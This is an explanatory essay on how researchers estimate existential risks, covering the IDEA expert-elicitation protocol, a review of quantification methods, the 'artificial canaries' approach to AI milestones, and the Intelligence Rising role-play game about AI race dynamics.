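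The conversion is rough. On a bell curve, an 80% interval is about 1.9 times as wide as a 50% interval, but the formula uses 1.6, so it makes panellists who report low confidence look surer than they are. Hemming and colleagues found that fitting curves instead made little difference to the graphs or the discussion, and panellists can correct their intervals in the second round. Asking for a confidence level is still useful because an earlier study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that people were less overconfident when they had to choose their own.

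A more serious drawback of averaging the ends of the intervals is that the combined interval is only as wide as the average panellist's, however much the panellists disagree. In the first round of the example, three of the four best guesses fell outside the combined interval. Hemming and colleagues therefore advise organisers to publish everyone's final estimates next to the combined one. They also cite two large re-analyses of past elicitations in which such averaging did worse than fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combining those distributions. They kept the simpler method for the time being because panellists understand it easily.

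### Tests against known answers

In one of the guide's examples, a group estimated the density of coral-eating crown-of-thorns starfish at Rib Reef in Australia. Their first estimates averaged 10.16, although all but one person had answered 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three people revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

Most of this large improvement came from one person. In a group of ten, that person would have had to answer about 100 to raise the average so much. The group's median was no higher than 0.5 before anybody spoke, so using the median instead of the average would have removed most of the error without a discussion. But the organisers would not have found out why one panellist disagreed so strongly.

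In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperatures, turtle strandings and the commercial catch of coral trout. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups and later compared the answers with monitoring data. They scored the answers on accuracy (the distance between the best guess and the truth), calibration (how often the intervals contain the truth) and informativeness (how narrow the intervals are). There is a trade-off between calibration and informativeness, because a panellist can nearly always capture the truth by giving a uselessly wide interval.

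Combined estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and both improved in the second round. The improvement is more informative, because averaging alone already favours groups. But every group saw the other answers and discussed them, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Fourteen questions are too few to judge one person's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person's 80% intervals would contain the true answer on nine or fewer of 14 independent questions about 13% of the time.

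A larger test took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, uses answers from 150 participants to 155 yes/no questions about world events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Participants worked remotely in groups of about ten. From the third year, the organisers put the previous year's best performers together without telling them, to test whether past accuracy predicts future accuracy. According to Hemming and colleagues' guide, it does, at least on similar questions.

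Hanea and colleagues also reported that tournament participants' answers were about as strongly correlated after discussion as before it. In this setting, at least, people seem to have exchanged information without simply following the group. This addresses a common objection to discussion, that panellists may start to copy one another and the group then loses the benefit of independent errors.

*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compared IDEA's forecasts with a simple average and with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. IDEA performed well against both, a good result for a procedure that needs only about ten people per group. The Good Judgment Project, a rival team with many more participants, won the tournament.

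Researchers have also used the protocol to predict whether published findings will replicate. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle and her co-authors asked five groups of five people to assess 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The participants' predictions were right for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 64% to 95%. The right baseline for comparison is the score from always predicting the more common outcome, which can be well above 50%.

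### From checkable questions to unprecedented ones

The tournament questions usually had answers within 12 months, and the experts could draw on similar past events. Neither is true of questions about a human-made pandemic that ends civilisation. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, noted that even the best forecasters in the tournament did much worse on questions about events more than a year ahead. They saw no obvious way to work out how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction.

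Very small probabilities are hard to check even when the events are ordinary. Suppose a panel gives each of 50 unrelated events a 1% chance, and none of them happens. There is about a 61% chance of that result if the panel is right, and still a 22% chance if the true probability of each event is 3%. The result therefore can't reliably distinguish a good estimate from one that is too low by a factor of three, and for human extinction there is no set of 50 comparable events.

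Some of the benefits should carry over to long-range questions. Discussion can correct a misreading of a question about 2100 as well as one about next year, and a second private estimate protects panellists from group pressure whatever the subject. But these steps only remove avoidable errors and cannot make up for missing knowledge. A panel's good calibration on starfish or elections is therefore weak evidence that its 2% estimate for a civilisation-ending pandemic is closer to the truth than 0.2%.

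Experts may also refuse to consider the question. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished exercise in which David Manheim asked infectious-disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many disputed that this could happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can be catastrophic, asked for a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and had them imagine what properties it would need. Only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health responses would always be sufficient. This kind of questioning can get experts past a reflexive "no", but a facilitator who argues for one side may also push them towards that side.

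### Ten ways to quantify an existential hazard

Beard, a researcher at the Centre, reviewed with two co-authors how people had arrived at published probabilities for 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods on rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
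|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Past frequencies and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
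| Weighted averages of opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation, including Delphi and IDEA | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known philosophical argument, the doomsday argument, uses almost no evidence. If humanity is 200,000 years old and we live at a random moment in its history, there is a 2.5% chance that we live in the last 2.5% of that history. Otherwise, at least 200,000 ÷ 39, or about 5,100, years remain. In another version, the chance of extinction within a century is 20%. Beard and colleagues thought such arguments could at most provide a starting probability to update with later evidence.

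Models make more use of evidence, but the modeller's assumptions can matter more than the data. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to calculate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Bayesian networks extend fault trees to handle failures that make one another more likely. Adapting a large climate or pandemic model scored best overall on quality, but few existential-risk researchers have the skills to do it properly.

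About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion. Surveys improve on a single opinion but can produce inconsistent numbers. In this invented example, three experts estimate the chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI and the chance that it then causes human extinction.

| Expert | AI built | Extinction if built | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
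| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the medians of the two parts gives 25%, but the median answer for the whole is 9%. An organiser could therefore get very different headline figures from the same people by choosing whether to ask for the parts or the whole.

Beard and colleagues found that no method was best overall, and every method scored low or very low on at least one criterion. They singled out enhanced solicitation, which means improving experts' judgements through training, questioning or discussion, as underused, and particularly recommended it for AI, where unstructured surveys were common. They also cited a study in which ice-sheet experts remained extremely uncertain, to show that elicitation can measure uncertainty without reducing it.

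This is a sensible recommendation, but the ratings were informal and nobody could base them on the methods' record of predicting existential catastrophes. Existential-risk researchers had also helped to develop IDEA. The case is strongest when IDEA is compared with existing practice, because an organisation that is going to ask experts about extinction anyway has little reason to object to two rounds of private estimates with a discussion in between.

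### Baum's reply

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, welcomed the review and extended it in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe from, say, nuclear war has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(war) × P(the harm reaches the threshold, given war).

If the chance of war is 10% and the chance that a war ends civilisation is 5%, the chance of a civilisation-ending war is 0.5%. The second probability depends on how well the survivors cope, so estimating it needs a different kind of analysis and probably a different panel, with specialists in farming and disaster recovery as well as military analysts. Baum added that catastrophes can unfold at different speeds or overlap, which complicates the calculation.

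He also found that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results. Baum thought that many decisions could depend on how people quantify these risks, but he argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. A laboratory manager, for instance, can replace a faulty air filter without first estimating the chance of a pandemic.

In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that rigour trades off against ease of use but said the field could easily improve on both. Their original review supports this. It cites evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, yet few of those who had published estimates reported any such training. The ratings also include an exception to Baum's rule, since weighted averages are harder to produce than ordinary surveys but scored no better. Beard and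 colleagues were also concerned that terms such as "existential catastrophe" can carry value judgements. This matters for a panel because experts who disagree about what counts as a catastrophe are answering different questions.

### Artificial canaries

Surveys about AI usually ask when a milestone will arrive. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) objected that these dates do not explain why experts disagree, what would change their minds or what to watch for in the meantime. They proposed asking experts which advances depend on which others. The Centre had published an earlier version of this idea as *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). A "canary" is a milestone that would give early warning of several more, named after the birds that coal miners used to detect bad air.

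The organisers first choose an event that would transform society and ask experts what currently prevents it. They ask each expert only about their own field. For example, they ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of their everyday methods, and psychologists which human abilities machines lack. The experts turn these limits into milestones and draw an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries, or early warning signs, are the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or form the only route to something important.

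Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated this with an imagined study of voter manipulation. People who run online influence campaigns might report that targets stop replying when they realise they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and might choose sentiment analysis, the detection of attitudes and emotions in text, as a canary.

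Their fuller example was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. They took the milestones from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields, then drew the arrows themselves and picked three candidate canaries.

| Candidate canary | What it means | What it might unlock |
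|---|---|---|
| Abstract representations | Separating an input into parts and attaching reusable symbols to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge and reusing it in new situations | Continual learning, revising old interpretations, drawing analogies, planning despite delayed rewards |
| Positing unobservables | Using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

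Cremer and Whittlestone called the map far from definitive because no panel had debated it. A panel would also find it hard to check every arrow, since 34 milestones allow 34 × 33 = 1,122 of them. Adding a few arrows could turn a different milestone into a canary.

By late 2026, AI had passed several of the later milestones on the map. Language models write grammatically, understand long texts and answer questions about images, and AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Bots can also hold fluent conversations, which largely removes the obstacle in the voter example, but this does not show that they change many votes.

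It is much less clear whether the canaries gave any warning. If the map was right, better abstract representations should have come before the advances in grammar and mathematics. But many abilities improved together as developers trained larger general-purpose models, and developers did not announce better representations as a separate step. The models may have learned such representations along the way or reached the later milestones without them. Flexible memory is just as hard to judge. AI agents can keep notes and look them up during long tasks, which one expert might count as flexible memory and another as a workaround for its absence.

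An early warning is also useful only if there is time to act on it. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that other advances might follow a canary very quickly, and that a good map could help developers progress faster. They still preferred an imperfect map to having each scholar guess alone, and thought it better to watch a few false canaries than to miss a real one.

The proposal would be easier to test if organisers combined it with IDEA. For each canary, they could fix a test in advance and ask a panel for a conditional probability, such as the chance that an AI system that passes a particular memory test by the end of 2027 will pass a particular test of continual learning within the following year. If continual learning arrived before memory, the arrow from memory to continual learning would be wrong.

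## Running Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising puts participants in the positions of those who would have to react to an AI milestone, such as a rival government, and lets them find out what the others do next. A panel can estimate when the milestone will arrive without considering those reactions.

### Why role-play

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compared the main ways people imagine the future of AI. Novelists and film-makers can imagine anything, but they have to entertain. AI is easier to show on screen if it has a body, so audiences see robots far more often than algorithms. Hardly anybody holds film-makers to account if their films mislead people about the future.

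Books by individual experts are better argued, but the experts tend to concentrate on topics from their own discipline, such as jobs for an economist or the nature of intelligence for a philosopher. Avin thought predictions in such books usually fare badly, partly because the experts miss feedback between different parts of the world.

Group exercises bring in more disciplines, but Avin warned that they risk groupthink and excessive caution. In scenario planning, participants explore possible futures as one team, so nobody is assigned to oppose the plan. In a role-play, they take opposing sides. If the American team restricts exports of computer chips, the people playing China decide how China responds, and the American team then has to deal with that response.

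Researchers in and around the Centre used group scenario writing to explore their own field's future. Beard, Cooke and colleagues, who described the exercise in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (2023), believed that nobody had applied foresight methods to the field before. They used ParEvo, the Centre's branching-story tool, in which stories that nobody continues die out. The participants then evaluated the results, and the organisers looked for themes, such as conflict and who brings about change. They concluded that the field needed ways to resolve its conflicts and a clearer idea of its goals.

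Two ParEvo writers who disagree about what a funder would do can write separate branches. This makes it easy to compare several futures, whereas a game session follows only one. But neither writer has to deal with the other's version. In a role-play, the players must settle the disagreement before the story can continue, so role-play is more useful when the main uncertainty is how people will respond to one another.

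Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, listed five conditions that make a subject suitable:

- the outcome depends on decisions by several parties
- their options are unclear
- large organisations may have to work together
- big changes are likely
- the decision-makers are in conflict.

The development of AI plausibly meets all five. They also cited research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted badly when they imagined themselves in the other party's position, but groups that acted out the conflict did much better. This is encouraging, but predicting a decision in one conflict is a much narrower task than playing through a decade of decisions about technologies that nobody has built.

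Avin also acknowledged that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail a role-play session, and that its quality depends heavily on the facilitator.

### From free-form play to a charity

Avin worked on the first version in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute. Over the next two years he developed it at CSER with James Fox, who later earned a doctorate in computer science at Oxford, and Ross Gruetzemacher, now a business professor at Wichita State University. CSER dates the tool's development from 2018.

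In these early free-form games, players could be presidents, generals, executives or campaigners, and could attempt anything they had time for. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using a random number generator. Players aimed to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten was supposed to be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening in real life. One three-player game ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income and China about to send 10,000 people to live on Mars.

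By early 2020 the designers had tested the game at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. But the roles and actions varied so much that patterns were hard to identify, so the designers began to standardize more of the rules.

| Period | Version | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to mid-2019 | Free-form | Open choice of roles and actions |
| September 2019 | Tabletop | Four fixed teams, scored resources and a tree of technologies |
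| From April 2020 | Online | Conditions for winning and losing, a simpler tree, and harmful side effects of AI |
| From 2023 | With a "policy tree" | Policies for governing advanced AI, drawn from recent research |

The tabletop version came out of a five-day workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Anders Sandberg and Eran Dror joined the three main designers. The designers held a second workshop in February 2020, then moved the game online because of the pandemic. They resumed in-person games in 2022, with players using laptops or phones to see the cards. CSER also lists an educational board game and free-form versions for large groups, AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

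The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs the game. It registered in November 2022, Avin is one of its three trustees, and its income was about £306,000 in the year to April 2025 (Open Charities, *Technology Strategy Roleplay*). The game's contributors transferred their rights in the game to the charity in 2024. The Centre still lists the game among its tools and invites organisations to enquire about sessions. The Centre's other links to the game are mainly through people. When Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Avin was a researcher at the Centre and Gruetzemacher was an affiliate.

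### The rules in order

**Teams and roles.** In the standard game, four teams play the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. In the 2019 version, each government team had a president and a defence minister, and each company team had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. Players received a sheet about their organisation and another about their character.

**Resources.** Each team has scores for hard power (mainly military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has AI "talent", which originally meant researchers and later also covered data and computing power. The facilitator keeps a score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10.

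**Negotiation and actions.** A round represents two years and takes about half an hour. Teams negotiate, then each commits to two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an introduction for players, specifies that at least one action must be public, while the other can be secret. With only two actions, a government that wants to regulate chatbots, protect its chip supply and prepare for an election can't do all three in the same round.

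Each team must also assign all its talent to basic research, which opens up new technologies, or to development, which turns existing ones into products and capabilities. A team can keep this work secret too.

In the technology tree, players need earlier technologies to reach later ones. The online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each card shows a reward. For example, "General Language Model" gives a team one more point of talent, the product "Prompt Continuation" adds a point of budget, and the capability "Automated Propaganda" adds a point of soft power. Advances also bring "concerns", such as misinformation, which reduce stability if nobody deals with them.

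At the fourth and last level, players can develop "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the game as a system that acts to achieve goals, or comprehensive AI services, a collection of more specialised systems.

**Uncertain outcomes.** The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If one success is enough, the chance of succeeding with *n* dice is

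1 − (2/3)ⁿ.

That is 33% with one die, 56% with two, 70% with three and 80% with four. American elections take place every two rounds, and the facilitator decides them with a roll that accounts for unemployment, foreign interference and other events in the game.

Teams can also research safety, but this uses up resources, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. When a team develops transformative AI, it rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. The facilitator nearly always offers the team a chance to delay first. If several teams deploy transformative AI, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. Two systems that each have an 80% chance of being safe have only a 64% chance of both being safe.

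Treaties can fail too. If the teams agree to slow down, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it will comply or cheat. The more effort the teams put into verifying the treaty, the harder it is to cheat.

A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI, or if one of its powers or its budget stays three points above the next-highest team's for a full turn. For instance, a team with a cyber power of 7 would win if no other team rose above 4 during that turn. Everyone loses if stability falls to zero or if somebody develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. A game usually lasts four to six rounds.

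In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what happened in secret. Players consider how well they achieved their characters' goals, discuss what surprised them and record any of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with. The facilitator also explains that the designers deliberately sped up AI progress in the game, because players could otherwise easily mistake its pace for a forecast.

### One turn with numbers

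In this example, the card's reward, the need to roll a 5 or 6, and the use of one die per point of talent come from the published rules. The starting scores, the rolls, the number of dice for each government action, and the assumption that one success is enough are invented.

Alphabet starts with four points of talent and Tencent with two. During the negotiation, the American team asks Alphabet to share its research with the government, and Alphabet asks for more visas for foreign researchers in return. The Chinese government and Tencent agree to try two routes to the same technology.

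| Team | Decision | Dice | Chance | Roll | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Public research on General Language Model | 4 | 80% | 2, 5, 3, 1 | Success |
| Tencent | Secret research on the same technology | 2 | 56% | 4, 1 | Failure |
| United States | Public action to issue more visas | 2 | 56% | 3, 3 | Failure |
| China | Secret action to steal Alphabet's research | 3 | 70% | 6, 2, 1 | Success |

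The table leaves out the teams' other six actions. The facilitator announces Alphabet's breakthrough and describes how the visa bill stalled in Congress, then privately tells the Chinese team that it has a copy of the research. Alphabet's talent rises to 5, and next round Alphabet can develop Prompt Continuation or Automated Propaganda. Alphabet and the American government will plan that round believing they are ahead. Stability stays at 7 because nobody has noticed the theft.

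The best strategy depends on the assumption that one success is enough. If Alphabet had instead put two dice into each of two equally useful projects, it would still have had an 80% chance of completing at least one, and also a 31% chance of completing both. It would therefore have done better by spreading its researchers out.

If each project needed two successes, the advice would be the opposite. Four dice on one project would succeed 41% of the time, while splitting them evenly between two projects would give a 21% chance of completing at least one. A designer who believes that breakthroughs need a critical mass of researchers should therefore require more than one success per project.

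### What the organiser has to choose

Time is usually the first constraint. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, a 2025 news report, said that a full game takes four to five hours and a shortened one about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts at a shorter version had not worked. Four to six half-hour rounds take two to three hours, not counting the introduction and debrief, so an organiser who is short of time should probably remove a round rather than cut the debrief. Players learn during the debrief which events came from their own decisions and which from the rules.

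Most of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed had 8 to 12 players, usually in teams of two or three. An organiser can add another company if there are more players. In early experiments, teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it had little to do and little effect on the outcome. Leaving out such teams makes the game better to play, but players then see the future only from the position of the most powerful. Avin and colleagues listed the absence of marginalised groups as a limitation.

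Online games are easier to arrange for people in different countries, but players were often more engaged and creative in person. Facilitators also found it easier to follow events in person. Online, they have to track several video calls and many private messages at once. Playing in person is normally the better choice when everyone can attend.

Free-form play is most useful for a group with its own question, such as how a health ministry might respond to a particular technology. It takes more preparation and relies more on the facilitator's expertise. In some early games, the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand. The structured version is more consistent from one session to the next and easier for newcomers. In *AGI development role playing game*, a former player described an adaptation for 8 to 20 people in which each group has goals, resources and weaknesses,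 and AI alignment researchers form a group of their own.

Expert players are more likely to attempt realistic actions. Many novices have some idea of what a president can do but know little about running an AI laboratory. As technologies accumulated, some players in the early structured games felt overwhelmed and chose research projects at random. Avin and colleagues found the game more useful for everyone when players already knew something about AI and their roles. For a mixed group, a sensible compromise would be to put at least one knowledgeable person on each team and send out the character sheets in advance.

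### Where the facilitator and designers shape the result

Players can propose anything, so the facilitator often has to set the odds on the spot. For example, facilitators have required additional rolls to nationalise an AI company in the United States, representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company, but have treated nationalisation in China as easier. If each roll had a 70% chance of success, a Chinese attempt that needed one roll would succeed 70% of the time, and an American attempt that needed three would succeed 34% of the time. The difference may be realistic, but it comes from the facilitator's view of the two political systems and affects the story whatever the players do.

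Facilitators also differ, for instance over how to decide whether an advanced AI system is safe. Only Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated the 43 games, and all three had helped design the rules. They acknowledged that they were similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that they recruited new facilitators through their professional networks.

Large war games often have a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to judge the results of actions. An organiser of Intelligence Rising could get some of the same benefit by asking a second person to question the facilitator's odds. The facilitator could also write down the odds before each roll so players can challenge them in the debrief.

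Other assumptions are built into the game. The designers made companies move ahead of governments unless governments regulate early or invest in anticipating new developments. They also chose which technologies exist, which ones lead to others and how soon players can reach the last level. Because the designers set the pace, players cannot learn from the game whether progress will be rapid, though they can decide how to respond to it.

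### Keeping up with real AI

The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to show players that progress might be quicker than they thought, and partly to keep the politics familiar. By 2024, they found that the game's pace had been surprisingly close to actual progress, and closer than their own expectations.

The designers also had to change other parts of the game. In 2019 they treated researchers as the scarce resource, because so many of the best worked at DeepMind. Computing power later became at least as important, and they added a separate mechanism for it after a player asked for one. They had also chosen large companies as teams and used start-ups only as occasional shocks, but start-ups went on to develop many of the leading systems. By March 2025, Axios was listing OpenAI and DeepSeek as examples of company teams.

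The technology tree is harder to keep current. General Language Model and Prompt Continuation are first-level cards, but such systems have been everyday products for several years. A game set in the present therefore has to start further along the tree, so the designers must either divide the remaining steps more finely or accept a shorter game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also recommended narrower games about specific risks. Technology Strategy Roleplay has since worked on the more specialised subject of AI in science. In a piece republished by The Living Library, Google DeepMind said it wanted to co-design a game on that subject, building on the charity's example. In a session listed in SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the two organisations and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency presented Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science.

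## What Intelligence Rising has shown and how far a game is evidence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about AI risk, and those playing companies had often spent earlier rounds warning governments about it. Real companies might behave the same way in a race, but the players may have deployed their systems simply because that was how to win the game.

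### Who played and what the facilitators recorded

The games add up to almost 200 hours of play. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often concerned about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups: university courses (7), think tanks and charities (7), student groups (6), non-academic training courses (6), AI companies (4), academic groups (3), insurers (2) and others (3). The list has no category for government bodies. Eight games were fully remote. Of the rest, only one was for a group outside Europe and the United States, a student group in Singapore.

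In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Their knowledge probably made their actions more realistic, but it also meant that many arrived with similar ideas about where AI was heading.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and international agreements. Facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games.

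For the review, Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not facilitated any games, gave each of the three facilitators their own completed forms. Each then privately listed what policymakers need to know, which events recurred, and how running the games had changed their views. Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers into themes. The facilitators had been sharing experiences with each other for years, so their answers were not independent, as they acknowledged.

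The review contains hardly any counts and mostly describes frequency with phrases such as "usually" or "in most games". For the games without a form, the facilitators relied mainly on memories up to four years old, and people are more likely to remember a game that ended in nuclear war than one that ended in a dull negotiation.

| Event | Reported frequency |
|---|---|
| Theft of AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
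| At least one team champions AI safety | Almost every game |
| Governments race by backing their own companies | Most games |
| Governments compete directly, often after nationalising companies | A large minority |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| Teams use nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Teams agree to slow down or develop AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one team cheating |
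| A team delays deployment because of safety concerns | Never |

### Races, treaties and slow governments

The most dangerous moment usually came near the end, when one side was about to deploy transformative AI. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to prevent this, fearing that its rival would dominate it permanently. The fighting never improved the outcome. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development but did not stop it, and reduced trust between the teams. The facilitators also found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building military power, perhaps because teams could do it in secret.

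Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously, then neglected it themselves in the last rounds or tried to get somebody else to pay for it. Government teams tended to react to problems that had already appeared, and some were still dealing with misinformation when companies were close to transformative AI. Governments that took strong early action on safety sometimes moved on to other goals. In a typical example, global stability fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

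The best endings followed early cooperation, years of building trust, and treaties with strict verification. Pausing before the last level of technology also helped. No team delayed deployment, but these pauses came earlier, before a team had a system to deploy. Negotiations that began in the last round usually failed.

These are plausible stories, and specialists in international relations would have expected many of them. That makes them easier to believe but means the games added less.

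### What came from the rules and what came from the players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed the rules relevant to each recurring event, so readers can separate some of what the designers put into the game from what the players did with it.

| Result | Built into the game | Left to the players |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | Companies pull ahead unless governments regulate or plan early | Whether governments do so |
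| Elections disrupt American policy | The American team faces an election every two rounds | How sharply a new president changes course |
| Companies side with their own country | Two teams are American and two are Chinese | Whether to work together |
| Several teams deploy AI in the last round | The facilitator can give everyone a breakthrough as an "independent discovery" | Whether to use it |
| Teams steal research | Secret actions and a score for cyber power | Whether to steal, and from whom |

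The finding about elections nearly restates the game's rules, while the finding about companies and their home countries comes more from how people played. Nobody told the players representing the Chinese government and Tencent to cooperate, but they often sat together and planned as one team.

Players also portrayed China as more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety. This is weak evidence about China. Only the American team had elections, and facilitators made it harder for that team to nationalise companies. The players were mostly American or European and less comfortable in Chinese roles. Some may have attributed their own concern about AI safety to the Chinese government. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

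The refusal to delay deployment was a real choice by the players, but the rules gave them a strong reason to make it. Suppose that a team's AI has an 80% chance of being safe and that another round of research would raise this to 95%. Let *q* be the chance that a rival deploys first and ends the game. If the team deploys now, it wins 80% of the time. If it waits, its chance of winning is

0.95 × (1 − *q*).

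Waiting is therefore the better way to win only if *q* is below about 16%. The calculation is different for a player who only wants to avoid a catastrophe. If the rival's system is also 80% safe, the chance of a safe ending after waiting is

0.95 − 0.15*q*,

which is never below 80%. So a player who was trying to win and a player who was trying to save the world would often make opposite choices. In the last round, waiting means giving up the win altogether.

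More games would not settle which motive real executives would have. If facilitators offered the choice in 40 independent games and nobody took it, the true rate would probably be below about 7%, but only for similar people playing under the same rules.

Players also have nothing real at stake. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, but it could also make them more cooperative, because they don't answer to shareholders or voters. They have to decide quickly, without the staff who would advise a president.

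The review has no control group, so it cannot show which features of the game caused which results. Organisers could test this by changing one rule and comparing the two versions. If a change reduced the share of games in which the losing side attacked from 80% to 40%, they would need roughly 20 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 43 games would have been just enough for one such comparison.

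The facilitators said the games had made them more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if Western states kept their autonomy. These changes are hard to interpret because the facilitators had designed the game and spent four years watching its assumptions play out. They also received a fixed fee for some of the games, though roughly half of the 43 were unpaid.

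### Testing role-play against real conflicts

There is better evidence that role-play can predict what people will do, but it comes from much simpler situations. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with two other ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. Everyone received a description of the conflict and a list of possible decisions. Some people, mostly students, chose the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, did the same using their expertise.

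Other participants, again mostly students, acted out the conflict, and each group's decision counted as its forecast. Each person received one role and stayed in character. In a dispute over nurses' pay, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, who had to step in if the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes. Most sessions lasted up to an hour.

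*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' demand for government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
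| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A plan to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

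Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, the chance of it beating them in all eight would be about 0.4%. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students, police educators and others had given median guesses that were higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-play (40%). More experienced game theorists did no better than less experienced ones.

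Running several role-plays of the same conflict improved accuracy further. The groups' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, including the takeover, where only 40% of groups chose correctly. The game theorists' most common answer was correct in three.

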